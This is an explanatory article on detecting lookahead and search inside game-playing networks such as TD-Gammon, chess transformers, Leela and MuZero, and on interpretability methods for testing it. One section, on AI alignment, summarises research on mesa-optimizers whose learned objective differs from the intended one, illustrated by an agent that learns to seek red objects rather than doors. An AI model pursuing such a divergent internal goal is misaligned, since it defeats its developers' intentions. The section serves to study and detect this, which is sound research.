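# Evaluation of Predicted Future States as a Marker of Lookahead in Game-Playing Networks

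## Positions, values and lookahead

A game-playing neural network takes a board as input and returns a move, or a score for every legal move. Training sets the network's numerical weights, so the people who built it may not know how it picks a move. It may respond to features of the current board, or it may internally represent possible future boards, assign a value to each, and pick the move that leads to the best one. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, can use these values of future boards as a marker of lookahead. This is difficult because a network can also contain values that do not belong to any future board.

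In one chess position, White has a king on g2 and a rook on a1. Black has a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and an undefended knight on d1. White can take the knight or move the rook to a8, which is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. One program has a stored rule that sends a rook to the enemy king's back row if the king stands there behind three unmoved pawns, the row is otherwise empty and the rook has an open file to it. The program checks these conditions on the current board and plays the rook to a8. A second program tries each move on a copy of the board and assigns a value to the resulting position. It gives 1, a certain win, to the position with the rook on a8, and perhaps 0.8 to the one where White has won the knight but Black still has three pawns. It plays the same move as the first program, but chooses it by evaluating the positions that could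 follow rather than by checking conditions on the current board.

Testing the two programs on other boards sometimes distinguishes them. If a black bishop is added on b4, it can drop back to f8 and block the check. The stored rule still sends the rook to a8, while the second program takes the knight. But adding a condition about bishops would fix the rule, and a trained network may hold a great many such conditions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent plays as if it planned and does better with extra computing time, but other mechanisms could produce that behaviour.

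The current position is the board that the network receives as input. An anticipated position is a board that would arise after one or more further moves and is not in the input. A move is one turn by one player, which chess players call a ply. The afterstate is the position just after a player's own move, before the opponent's reply or the next dice roll. Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on learning from reward, that afterstates are convenient in games because a player knows what board each move will produce but not how the opponent will answer.

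The position that justifies a move may come later than the afterstate. In a puzzle from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates with rook to h4. In the afterstate, the knight is about to be captured, and a simple count of pieces would give the position a lower score. The checkmate that justifies the knight move comes two moves later, at the end of the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides.

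### The value of a move and the value of a position

A policy gives the probability of each legal move in a position. The value of a position or move depends on how play continues, so Sutton and Barto define values relative to a policy. The state value V(s) is the expected sum of future rewards when the player follows the policy from position s onward. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected sum when the player first makes move a in position s and follows the policy afterwards. In chess the only reward is the result, say 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so both values are the expected result of the game. Many networks have a policy head that outputs the move probabilities and a separate value head that outputs the expected result from the current position.

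For the best possible play, Sutton and Barto connect the two kinds of value by the equation

q\*(s,a) = E[R + γ v\*(S′)]

where R is the reward that arrives at once, S′ is the next state, γ is a discount on later rewards, and E averages over whatever chance allows. In chess almost all of this drops out. Count every turn by either player as a step. No reward arrives before the game ends, a late win is worth as much as an early one, and the rules fix the next board exactly. What remains is

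Q(s,a) = V(s′)

with s′ the position after move a. The last move of a game needs a remark, because Sutton and Barto book the result as a reward and give a finished game the value zero. With V defined as the expected result, a checkmated board has the value 1 for the winner, and the equation holds there too.

Both sides of the equation must give the value for the same player. If a program computes V for the player whose turn it is, then V(s′) is the value for the opponent, who moves next, and the equation becomes Q(s,a) = −V(s′). A test that omits the minus sign will rank the moves in reverse order.

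The score of a move is the same number as the value of the resulting position, and a network can compute it without representing that position. Suppose one network maps a board and a move directly to a score, while another constructs every afterstate and evaluates it. If both are accurate, they give the same scores on every board. Sutton and Barto write that the optimal action-value function "effectively caches the results of all one-step-ahead searches", so a player who has it can pick the highest-valued move without knowing anything about the positions that follow. Move scores alone, even accurate ones, therefore cannot be used to tell whether the network represented any future position.

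The errors that real networks make can help slightly in distinguishing afterstate evaluation from direct move scoring. Suppose two positions differ only in where a white knight stands, on b1 in one and on e2 in the other. Moving the knight to c3 produces the same afterstate from both, so a program that evaluates afterstates must give the two moves the same score. A direct move scorer has to assess each pair of position and move separately, as Sutton and Barto observe of tic-tac-toe, so its two scores may differ. A clear difference is evidence against exact evaluation of the afterstate, but equal scores are only weak evidence for it, since a well-trained move scorer would also produce them.

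### Lookahead, search and plans

Lookahead is choosing a move by means of information about positions that would follow it. Search is lookahead that generates several alternatives and compares them by a score. A plan is a represented sequence of future moves. The three come apart:

| Computation | Lookahead | Search | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a rule about the current position | no | no | no |
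| Recalling a memorised sequence of moves | no | no | yes |
| Following one line and playing its first move because the line ends well | yes | no | yes |
| Valuing the position after each legal move and taking the best | yes | yes | no, only single moves |
| Building a tree of continuations and valuing the positions at its ends | yes | yes | yes |

Authors define planning, lookahead and search differently, which matters when comparing their claims. Sutton and Barto count the one-step comparison of next positions as planning, though they call it "almost degenerate". Bush and colleagues require more. In their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Jenner and colleagues claim lookahead along a single line of play and reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines,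 which they did not test.

Classical tree search extends the one-step comparison. The program generates continuations to some depth, applies its evaluator to the positions at the ends, and passes the values back to the current position, assuming that each player always picks their best option. Searching deeper usually helps because evaluators are imperfect, and a search that reached the end of the game would not need an evaluator.

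According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), the strongest chess engines combine such a search with a neural network that supplies the values. In these engines, as in the older backgammon program TD-Gammon, ordinary code that anyone can inspect produces the future boards. The harder case is a network that runs alone and chooses a move in one forward pass, a single run from input to output. Jenner and colleagues studied the network of the engine Leela Chess Zero running this way and found evidence of learned lookahead.

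### Four requirements

For the valuation of future positions to serve as a marker of lookahead by comparison, four things have to hold.

1. The network represents an anticipated position, at least in the parts that bear on the decision.
2. A value signal varies with that position, and is higher when the position is better for the player.
3. This holds for more than one alternative.
4. The signal affects the move that the network chooses.

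Without the first requirement, nearly every competent policy network would pass the test. A policy head computes a score for each legal move, training has raised the scores of good moves, and the scores determine which move is chosen. These scores cover many alternatives and, by the equation above, could even equal the values of the afterstates. A network can do all of this without representing a future board.

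The second requirement is hard to check because V(s), the value of the current position, is already a forecast. It changes whenever the player's prospects change, so a signal that varies with the future course of the game may still represent the value of the current position rather than a predicted future one.

A network could look ahead by representing one future position, evaluating it as good, and playing toward it without comparing it with any other. To count as search, the process must also involve at least one rejected alternative with its own value. The definition in Bush and colleagues does not expressly include this condition.

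The fourth requirement guards against counting values that the policy head does not use. Such values can arise when a policy head and a value head share most of their layers, because training the value head can lead the shared layers to compute values for it alone.

### Probes, ablation and activation patching

The evidence on these points comes from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes during a forward pass. Researchers have three main tools for working with them.

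A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations, such as the square on which a piece will land two moves later. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its limitations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but not that the network uses it. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a larger classifier can "learn the task", so that high accuracy reflects the probe and not the network. Baselines help detect this problem. Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, and Bush and colleagues trained theirs on the raw board. If a probe does about as well on the raw board as on the activations, it gives no reason to think that the network computed the information.

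Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several ways to do this, including setting activations to zero or replacing them with a mean, random values, or values from another input. A drop in performance shows that the component mattered but not what it carried, and part of the drop may come from giving later layers values unlike any they met in training. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, addressed both problems in a Sokoban network. They erased only what the channels in the supposed plan had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the rest from the current board. They then compared the drop in performance with the drop from doing the same to an equal number of channels outside the supposed plan.

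Activation patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In the version that Jenner and colleagues use, the researcher runs the network on the original board and on a slightly changed one, then runs the original again with a single activation copied from the changed board. If the output shifts markedly, that activation held information that differs between the two boards and that the network needed for its choice.

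*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates a test of sufficiency with a language model. The experimenter copies an activation from a run that produces the answer "Paris" into a run that would otherwise produce "Rome". If the output shifts toward "Paris", the activation was enough to cause that answer in the new context. *PatchLens* treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information lies elsewhere. This inference is unreliable if the network stores the information in two places, because the untouched copy can still produce the original answer.

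Patching detects only what differs between the two boards, so the argument depends heavily on how the board is altered. A large change disturbs almost every activation and so isolates nothing. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of boards that differ in one small detail that changes the best move. Even then, patching only locates a difference that affects the choice of move, and further work has to show that this difference concerns the value of an anticipated position.

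### Why the question matters in AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In this field, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, policies or plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. This definition bears directly on game-playing networks. Hubinger called it "very mechanistic" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. It concerns what happens inside a system, not how purposeful the system looks. The person who designed a bottle cap searched for a way to keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself runs no search, so it is not an optimizer.

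A training process is an optimizer because it searches over weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes, and they lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If the agent chooses actions by evaluating the positions it expects to reach, a researcher might find the difference earlier by comparing the values it assigns to standing at a blue door and at a red object.

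Hubinger and colleagues give an example that returns to the problem of move scores: TreeQN, an agent that computes its action values by a tree search over internal representations of future states. TreeQN's designers built the search in, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network trained to output action values could in principle learn a similar algorithm. Both networks would output a list of action values, Q(s,a).

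The four requirements partly overlap with this definition. A value signal that covers several options and influences the choice is part of what one would look for in an optimizer. However, the definition does not require the options to be future positions, and it does require an explicit objective, whereas a value signal might be an estimate built from many rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. An agent with a fixed rule of heading for the nearest red thing would go just as wrong among the blue doors, and researchers searching its activations for future values would find none.

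## Programs that generate the next position and then evaluate it

When ordinary code generates the future positions, the program may evaluate future states even though its network evaluates only the board it receives. Judging a claim about lookahead therefore starts with deciding which parts of the program count as the network and whether those parts generate the future position.

A log of the network's inputs during a single choice of move usually shows whether the network or the code around it generates future positions. If the program runs the network once, on the current board, any future position has to be generated inside the network. If the program runs it once per legal move, with a different board each time, code outside the network has produced those boards.

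### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro developed TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. In backgammon, two players with 15 pieces each move in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, as the dice allow. The first player to take all their pieces off the end wins. The win is called a "gammon" and counts double if the loser has not taken any off. A player who lands on a single opposing piece, called a blot, sends it back to the start. A player cannot land on a point held by two opposing pieces.

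The network's input is a list of 198 numbers describing one board. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the encoding. Every point has four numbers for White's pieces and four for Black's:

- 1 in the first place for a single piece
- 1 in the second place for two or more pieces
- 1 in the third place for exactly three
- (n − 3)/2 in the fourth place if the number of pieces n is above three

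That makes 192 inputs. Two more give the number of pieces waiting to re-enter after a hit, two give the number already off the board, and two show whose turn it is. The inputs don't include the dice or a second board.

The inputs feed a hidden layer of 40 units in the first version and 80 in some later ones. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squashes it into the range from 0 to 1. The output layer does the same with the hidden units' values. The simplest version has a single output, which estimates White's chance of winning. The full program has four outputs, which estimate the chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon for each side.

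Tesauro trained the network on games that it played against itself, using a method called TD(λ), short for temporal difference learning. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the change in the weights after each move as

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k)

with the sum running over k from 1 to t. Here w stands for all the weights of the network and t counts the moves. Y(t) is the network's output for the board at step t, and Y(t+1) is its output for the next board. The learning rate α is a small number that sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇Y(k) gives, for every weight, how much the output for board k would rise if that weight rose slightly. The factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly a new error corrects the outputs for earlier boards. Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, used α = 0.1 and λ =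 0.7, so a board three moves back counts with a weight of 0.7³, or about 0.34. When the game ends, the actual result takes the place of Y(t+1).

Each update moves the value of a position toward the value of the position that followed it. Over many games, a position's value comes to reflect what usually happens later, although the network receives only one position at a time.

To choose a move, which in backgammon means everything the player does with one roll, the program goes through four steps:

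1. It lists the legal moves for the roll, typically about 20.
2. It makes each move on a copy of the board, which gives one afterstate per move.
3. It encodes each afterstate as 198 numbers and runs the network on it.
4. It plays the move whose afterstate has the best value for the side that is moving.

When the network has a single output for White's chances, White picks the next position with the highest value and Black picks the one with the lowest. Tesauro remarks that such a program does not have to learn a "forward model", a mapping from actions to the states they lead to, because acting in a game means picking the next state from a list, which the rules supply.

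### Versions and results

Later versions searched further and did better against strong human players. The figures in this table come from *Applications and Case Studies*, and the scores are in points.

| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Moves searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 40 | 300,000 | 1 | level with the best other programs |
| 1.0 | 80 | 300,000 | 1 | −13 in 51 games against Robertie, Magriel and others |
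| 2.0 | 40 | 800,000 | 2 | −7 in 38 games against various grandmasters |
| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | 2 | −1 in 40 games against Robertie |
| 3.0 | 80 | 1,500,000 | 3 | +6 in 20 games against Kazaros |

The sources disagree on some details. The chapter lists 160 hidden units for version 3.0 in its text but 80 in its table, and Tesauro's own articles report that the first 40-unit network trained on 200,000 games. The matches are also short. Players can double the stakes during a game, and a gammon at doubled stakes is worth four points, so a six-point lead after 20 games proves little.

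Tesauro's tests against other programs used far more games. Over 10,000 games, the best network without any built-in backgammon knowledge won 66.2% against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. The best network that learned from expert moves won 59.4%.

From version 1.0 onward, the input also included hand-made features. Tesauro gives the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit as examples of features useful for good play. The probability of being hit summarises the opponent's possible next rolls. Such a feature would give the network information about the future without a future board, so a check of the boundary has to cover every input, not only the squares or points.

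The table does not isolate the effect of the deeper search, because the amount of training also changed. The chapter reports a clearer gain from later work by Tesauro and Galperin (1997), who sampled continuations instead of searching them all. This cut the error rate in live play by a factor of four to six, taking five to ten seconds per move.

### One roll, searched one and two moves deep

An example with invented numbers shows how deeper search can change the choice of move. White has rolled and has three sensible moves. Move A leaves a blot one point away from a black piece, move B leaves no blot, and move C leaves a blot seven points away. The network estimates White's chance of winning at 0.56 after A, 0.54 after B and 0.51 after C, so a program that evaluates only the afterstates plays A.

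A program that searches two moves deep also considers Black's next turn. Two dice give 21 distinct rolls. Each of the six doubles has a probability of 1/36, and each of the 15 mixed rolls has a probability of 1/18. For each roll, the program tries Black's replies and keeps the one that leaves White with the lowest value. It then averages these values, weighted by the probability of each roll.

Suppose no other black piece is in range and nothing blocks the way. Black then hits the blot in A with any roll that contains a 1. These six rolls make up 11 of the 36 throws. Only 6-1, 5-2 and 4-3 hit the blot in C, and they make up 6 of the 36. To keep the sums short, suppose also that rolls of the same kind leave White with the same value.

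| Move | Value of the afterstate | White's value after Black's best reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.34 after 11 throws, 0.60 after 25 | 0.521 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.48 after the 6 doubles, 0.55 after 30 | 0.538 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.33 after 6 throws, 0.53 after 30 | 0.497 |

For A the average is (11 × 0.34 + 25 × 0.60)/36. The program now plays B.

The value of 0.56 for A was already an estimate of White's chances with Black about to roll, so it should have included the danger to the blot. If the network's values were exact, the averaging would change nothing, because

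V(s′) = Σ p(r) min V(s″)

where s′ is White's afterstate, p(r) is the probability of roll r, s″ ranges over the afterstates that Black can reach with that roll, and every V is White's chance of winning. Searching deeper helps when the network judges the later boards more accurately than the earlier one.

It also requires about 420 runs of the network per candidate move instead of one, because there are 21 rolls and about 20 replies to each. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 therefore did this only for the four or five moves that ranked highest after the first step.

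Tesauro found that the network's absolute values were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although good play often depends on much smaller differences. The program still chose good moves. He explains that the candidate positions are all small changes to the same board, so the network's errors on them are about equal and cancel when the program compares them. Someone testing a value signal should therefore check whether it ranks the alternatives from one board correctly, since its average error over unrelated boards can be large even when the ranking is good.

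### The network inside TD-Gammon

The TD-Gammon program as a whole represents several boards that have not yet arisen, gives the better ones higher values and uses those values to choose its move, so it meets all four requirements for lookahead by comparison. Its network, however, receives each afterstate as input, as the current position, so the network's weights need not contain any lookahead.

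Early in training, the network's weights almost certainly contained no lookahead. Tesauro found that the network first learned a linear function of the raw board, which gives each feature a fixed value regardless of the rest of the position. For example, blots are bad and points held by two pieces are good. Such a weighted sum cannot compute the opponent's possible replies. Yet with the surrounding code making the moves and comparing the afterstates, the program already played better than a typical human beginner.

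The finished program's strengths are consistent with this. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, analysed dozens of its games and judged it better than humans in vague positions that call for judgement. He found it weaker in technical positions that a person can calculate. *A Parallel Network That Learns Backgammon* describes this sort of judgement as estimating the value of a board from its patterns, without explicitly calculating what will follow. Some of the hidden units could still have computed something about later moves, but TD-Gammon's success gives no reason to think so.

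The training method does not affect the point either. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair replaced temporal difference learning with simple hill-climbing, a search that keeps changes to the weights when they improve play, and still obtained a competitive evaluation function from a network with about 4,000 weights.

Overlooking the boundary between the program and the network can spoil an experiment. Suppose a researcher records the network's activations while TD-Gammon is choosing a move, and trains a probe to read the board after the move from them. The probe will do very well on one of the recorded runs, because the program has just fed that board to the network. The result would look like evidence that the network represents a future position, but the probe would only be recovering the network's input. The baseline for such a probe has to be the input to the same run, not the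 current board.

### Three kinds of chess network

For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind took 10 million human chess games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the win percentage for every position and every legal move. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict one of three things. Each choice divides the work differently between the network and the surrounding code.

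The state-value network predicts the win percentage for the player to move. To choose a move, outside code makes each legal move and runs the network on the resulting board. The opponent is then the player to move, so the code plays the move with the lowest value.

The action-value network takes the current board and the name of a move, such as e2e4, and predicts the win percentage for that move. The code runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted win percentage.

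The behavioural cloning network learns to imitate Stockfish's choice of move. It takes only the current board as input and returns a probability for every move, and the code plays the most probable legal one.

Only the state-value network ever receives a future board. Inside the action-value and cloning networks, any representation of the next position would have to be the network's own work. The researchers compared the three in small versions with 9 million weights:

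| Training target | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's move chosen | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Cloning | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 76%. The action-value network leads clearly when all three networks learn from the same games, but it also gets about 30 times as many training examples, because each position provides a value for each of its roughly 30 legal moves. When each network is trained on 40 million examples, the action-value network's lead over the state-value network disappears. The researchers attribute the cloning network's weakness to its training data, which record only the best move, not how good the others were.

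So a network that is not given the next board can play about as well as one that is, and we cannot tell from its playing strength whether it constructs that board internally.

When the researchers removed the filter for legal moves, the cloning network's first choice was still legal on 99.5% of test boards. The network had evidently learned what the rules permit. It would need this knowledge to generate positions, but recognising a legal move requires much less than working out the board it leads to. The researchers also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed, because a transformer might carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Extra layers would help with many kinds of computation, so the rise is weak evidence for a search inside the network.

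The largest action-value network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. Part of this performance came from outside code. The network receives no history of the game, so the code checked whether a move would bring about a draw by repetition and reset the value of any such move to 50%. The network also had trouble finishing won games, because every forced mate had the same training value of 100%. In one game the 9-million-weight version chose a mate in five moves over a mate in three, and nothing ensured that it would follow the longer line on its next turn. To prevent aimless play, the program as a whole did use search when the top five moves all scored above 99%. The code ran Stockfish on those positions and, if Stockfish also evaluated the five moves as winning, played the one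 that Stockfish rated highest.

The same work shows what code outside a network can add to it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from self-play, and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero both have a policy head and a value head. The researchers ran each engine in three ways: playing the policy head's first choice, playing the move whose afterstate the value head rated best, and using full tree search.

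| Engine | Policy head alone | Value head on every afterstate | Tree search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

These Elo ratings come from a single tournament. Both engines' ratings rose when code built the afterstates, and rose more with a deeper tree. Leela's policy head took 4.3 milliseconds per move, while the value-head method took 116.8 milliseconds because it called the network separately for each legal move.

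Leela's developers have since moved to a transformer they call ChessFormer. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* cites a comparison in which ChessFormers of similar size beat the DeepMind networks with less computation.

### MuZero's predicted states

In all the programs discussed so far, either the game's rules produced the future board or there was no evidence of a future board. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, produces future states with a learned component. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), AlphaZero has access to the true dynamics of the game, while MuZero learns them from experience and searches over its own predictions.

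*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero's three functions. The representation function turns the current board into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The prediction function takes any hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as policy and value heads do.

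The search itself is ordinary code, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of hidden states through many short simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and, at every state z that it passes, follows the move a with the highest

Q(z,a) + c · π(a|z) · √(Σ N(z,b)) / (1 + N(z,a))

Q(z,a) is the average value so far after move a, and π(a|z) is the probability the policy gives that move. N(z,a) counts how often the search has tried the move, and the sum under the root adds up these counts for all moves b. The factor c sets the weight of the second term, which favours moves that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried. At the end of the path, the dynamics function produces one new hidden state, the prediction function estimates its value, and the code includes that value in the averages along the path. After the simulations,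 MuZero picks a move with probability proportional to how often the search tried it, or favours the most-tried moves more strongly, depending on a setting.

MuZero's training corrects the predicted rewards, policies and values, but it does not require the hidden state after a move to contain the board after that move. A hidden state that carries the right value might therefore represent no position. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) gives grounds for this doubt, because it finds that the path of predicted hidden states often diverges from the states that the representation function computes from the real later observations.

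In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to turn hidden states back into boards or game screens, to see what the predicted states contain. They used Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board) and three Atari games. In the two board games, the decoded boards matched the real ones well after a few predicted moves but were blurred after 20. The decoded Atari screens were less accurate, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout. Because the decoder was part of the training, the networks were trained to keep their hidden states decodable. Playing strength stayed about the same, but the experiment shows what a MuZero network can hold in its hidden states, and one trained without a decoder may hold less.

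Since the search code applies no rules below the root, the tree also contains impossible positions. Guei and colleagues decoded a Gomoku tree in which some branches put a stone on an occupied point and others continued after the game was over. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had won. The decoded boards for such states were blurred, but the values still favoured Black, and across 500 games the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. The result of the game had evidently passed from one hidden state to the next. A correct value at a predicted state therefore does not prove that the state represents a possible board, so tests for anticipated positions need to check the board and the value separately.

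### How the error grows with depth

The value error grew with the number of predicted moves in Go, but levelled off at around 0.2 in Gomoku. Tree search relies on averages over many states. When Guei and colleagues averaged the Go values over 15 or 30 successive states, the error fell sharply, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Averaging made no difference in the video game Pong.

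MuZero's play kept improving with more simulations in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman it got worse once the number of simulations reached the thousands. The board-game result supports the view that MuZero's search really evaluates future states, since a larger search tree would not help if its values reflected nothing relevant to the game.

He and colleagues measured the error in another way, on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on Breakout. They took a sequence of h actions and compared the rewards that it really brings with the rewards that the model predicts for it:

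error = |Σ γ^k r(t+k) − Σ γ^k u(k)|

Both sums run over k from 0 to h − 1, r is the real reward, u the predicted one and γ the discount on later rewards. This measure does not use the value output, so it tests the dynamics function and its reward predictions. Errors were close to zero over short sequences and grew steadily with length, even within the 5 or 10 steps that training had covered.

The model's errors were also larger for actions that MuZero was unlikely to take. This matters for any claim that MuZero compares actions, because the alternatives it rejects are often ones it rarely took in training. He et al. tested this by removing the policy's guidance from the search and replacing the value output with random playouts inside the model. This unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with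 the true dynamics. With the policy's guidance restored, search beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. They conclude that the policy steers the search toward actions for which the model is more accurate. They also speculate that MuZero may owe its success less to planning than to the richer values and policies that the model helps it learn. They did not test board games, where Guei et al. found the predictions more robust.

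If only MuZero's prediction function counts as the network, MuZero resembles TD-Gammon, because that function evaluates whatever state it receives. If the representation and dynamics functions count too, the network produces the future state itself. Code outside the network still decides which moves to simulate, keeps the average values, and compares the moves to choose one.

The table sorts the systems by these three jobs. For entries marked "nothing outside the network", a reader can determine whether a future position exists only from the activations, not from the program's code or its log of inputs.

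| System | What produces the future position | What values it | What compares the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | code applying the rules | network | code |
| State-value chess network | code applying the rules | network | code |
| AlphaZero or Leela with tree search | code applying the rules | value head | tree search code, guided by the policy head |
| MuZero | learned dynamics function | prediction function | tree search code, guided by the policy |
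| Action-value chess network | nothing outside the network | network, as a score for board and move | code |
| Cloning chess network | nothing outside the network | no separate value output | network, through its move probabilities |
| Leela's policy head alone | nothing outside the network | nothing outside the network | network, through its move probabilities |

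## Telling the value of a future position from the value of the current one

A probe trained on a chess network's activations may accurately predict how good the board will be three moves later while only reading the network's estimate for the current position. Along the best line of play, the two positions have the same value, so the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the network evaluates the future position.

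### Equal values along the best line

A perfect player always picks the move with the highest action value, so v\*(s) is the largest q\*(s,a) among the legal moves. Substituting Sutton and Barto's equation for q\* gives the Bellman optimality equation:

v\*(s) = max E[R + γ v\*(S′)]

The maximum runs over the legal moves. In chess, R, γ and the average over chance drop out as before. White wants a high result and Black a low one, so with every value written from White's viewpoint the equation splits in two:

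V(s) = max V(s′) if White is to move

V(s) = min V(s′) if Black is to move

Let s₀ be the current position and s₁, s₂ and so on the positions along the principal variation. White's best move reaches the maximum, so V(s₁) = V(s₀). Black's best reply reaches the minimum, so V(s₂) = V(s₁). The same step repeats to the end of the line:

V(s₀) = V(s₁) = V(s₂) = … = V(sₙ)

In the puzzle where White gives up a knight on g6 and mates two moves later, all four boards have the value 1 for White, including the one where Black is about to take the knight. From the perspective of the player to move, the values are 1, −1, 1 and −1. A probe that predicts the value a fixed number of moves ahead therefore only has to learn whether to keep or flip the sign of the current value.

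A probe for "the value in three moves" that is trained on best lines therefore gets the same activations and labels as a probe for the current value, so its accuracy cannot distinguish the two values.

Perfect play in chess can only lead to 1, 0 or −1, so a value such as 0.70 is an estimate. The equality still holds within one tree search, because the search takes the value at the root from one of the positions where it stops. If the researcher runs separate searches on s₀ and s₃, the labels will differ a little, since the search from s₃ reaches three moves further. A probe might then fit the s₃ labels better than the s₀ labels even with no trace of s₃ in the activations, because the later search may give a more accurate estimate of the same quantity.

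### Imperfect play, dice and step costs

Take a position with three legal moves, A, B and C, which lead to positions worth 0.70, 0.45 and 0.20. With perfect play it is worth 0.70. Now suppose the player chooses A 80% of the time, B 15% and C 5%. The maximum gives way to an average over the policy π,

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) V(s′)

and the position is worth about 0.64. The value rises to 0.70 if the player finds A and falls to 0.20 if the player blunders with C, so current and future values do come apart. However, these changes average out to zero over the moves that the player really makes. If a probe has only the current board to go on and must predict the value of whichever position comes next, its best guess, the one with the smallest average squared error, is again the current value.

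The value of a backgammon position changes when the dice are rolled, but nothing on the board predicts the roll, and the average value over all rolls equals the value before the roll. To get a label that differs predictably from the current value, the researcher has to specify the roll, for instance by asking what White's chances will be if Black throws 6-1.

A network's own estimates may violate the Bellman equation. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found many chess puzzles in which Leela's policy head ranked one move first but its value head rated the position after another move higher.

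Penalties for each step, which are common in puzzle games, do little to separate the future value from the current one. Suppose an agent earns 10 for finishing a puzzle and loses 0.1 with every step. With 20 steps to go, the position is worth 8. Five steps later on the best path, it is worth 8.5. The gain is 0.5 in every puzzle, so a probe for the later value can add a constant to the current value. With a discount factor γ and a reward only at the end, the probe can multiply by a constant instead, because the value after k steps is V(s₀)/γ^k.

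Rewards along the way are more useful. For example, the agent might also earn 1 for pushing a box onto a target. If it does so within the next five steps, a position worth 8 now will lead to one worth 7.5, because the agent will have already collected part of the total. If no box reward is due that soon, a position worth 8 now will lead to one worth 8.5. A probe that predicts both later values correctly must use more than the current value, but it could be decoding the approaching reward rather than the later position.

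### The moves that the player rejects

In the position worth 0.70 under perfect play, move A leads to a position also worth 0.70, while B and C lead to positions worth 0.45 and 0.20. A signal that carries only the current value is 0.70 for all three moves. If the network values the next positions, the signal should instead be 0.45 for B and 0.20 for C. Both kinds of signal are 0.70 for A, so researchers need to examine the rejected moves, B and C, to tell them apart.

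A probe for the value of a future position should be tested on pairs of boards that have the same current value but different values after a rejected move. A correlation across many boards is not enough, because good positions tend to have several good moves, so a probe that reads only the current value will also predict the values of rejected moves fairly well.

For example, in the earlier position, White's rook on a1 can either mate on a8 or capture the knight on d1. Adding a black bishop on g6 gives one board, and adding it on h5 instead gives a second. The mate works on both boards, so the current value of each is 1. If White takes the knight, the game is roughly level on the first board, but on the second the bishop captures the rook and leaves White with a bare king.

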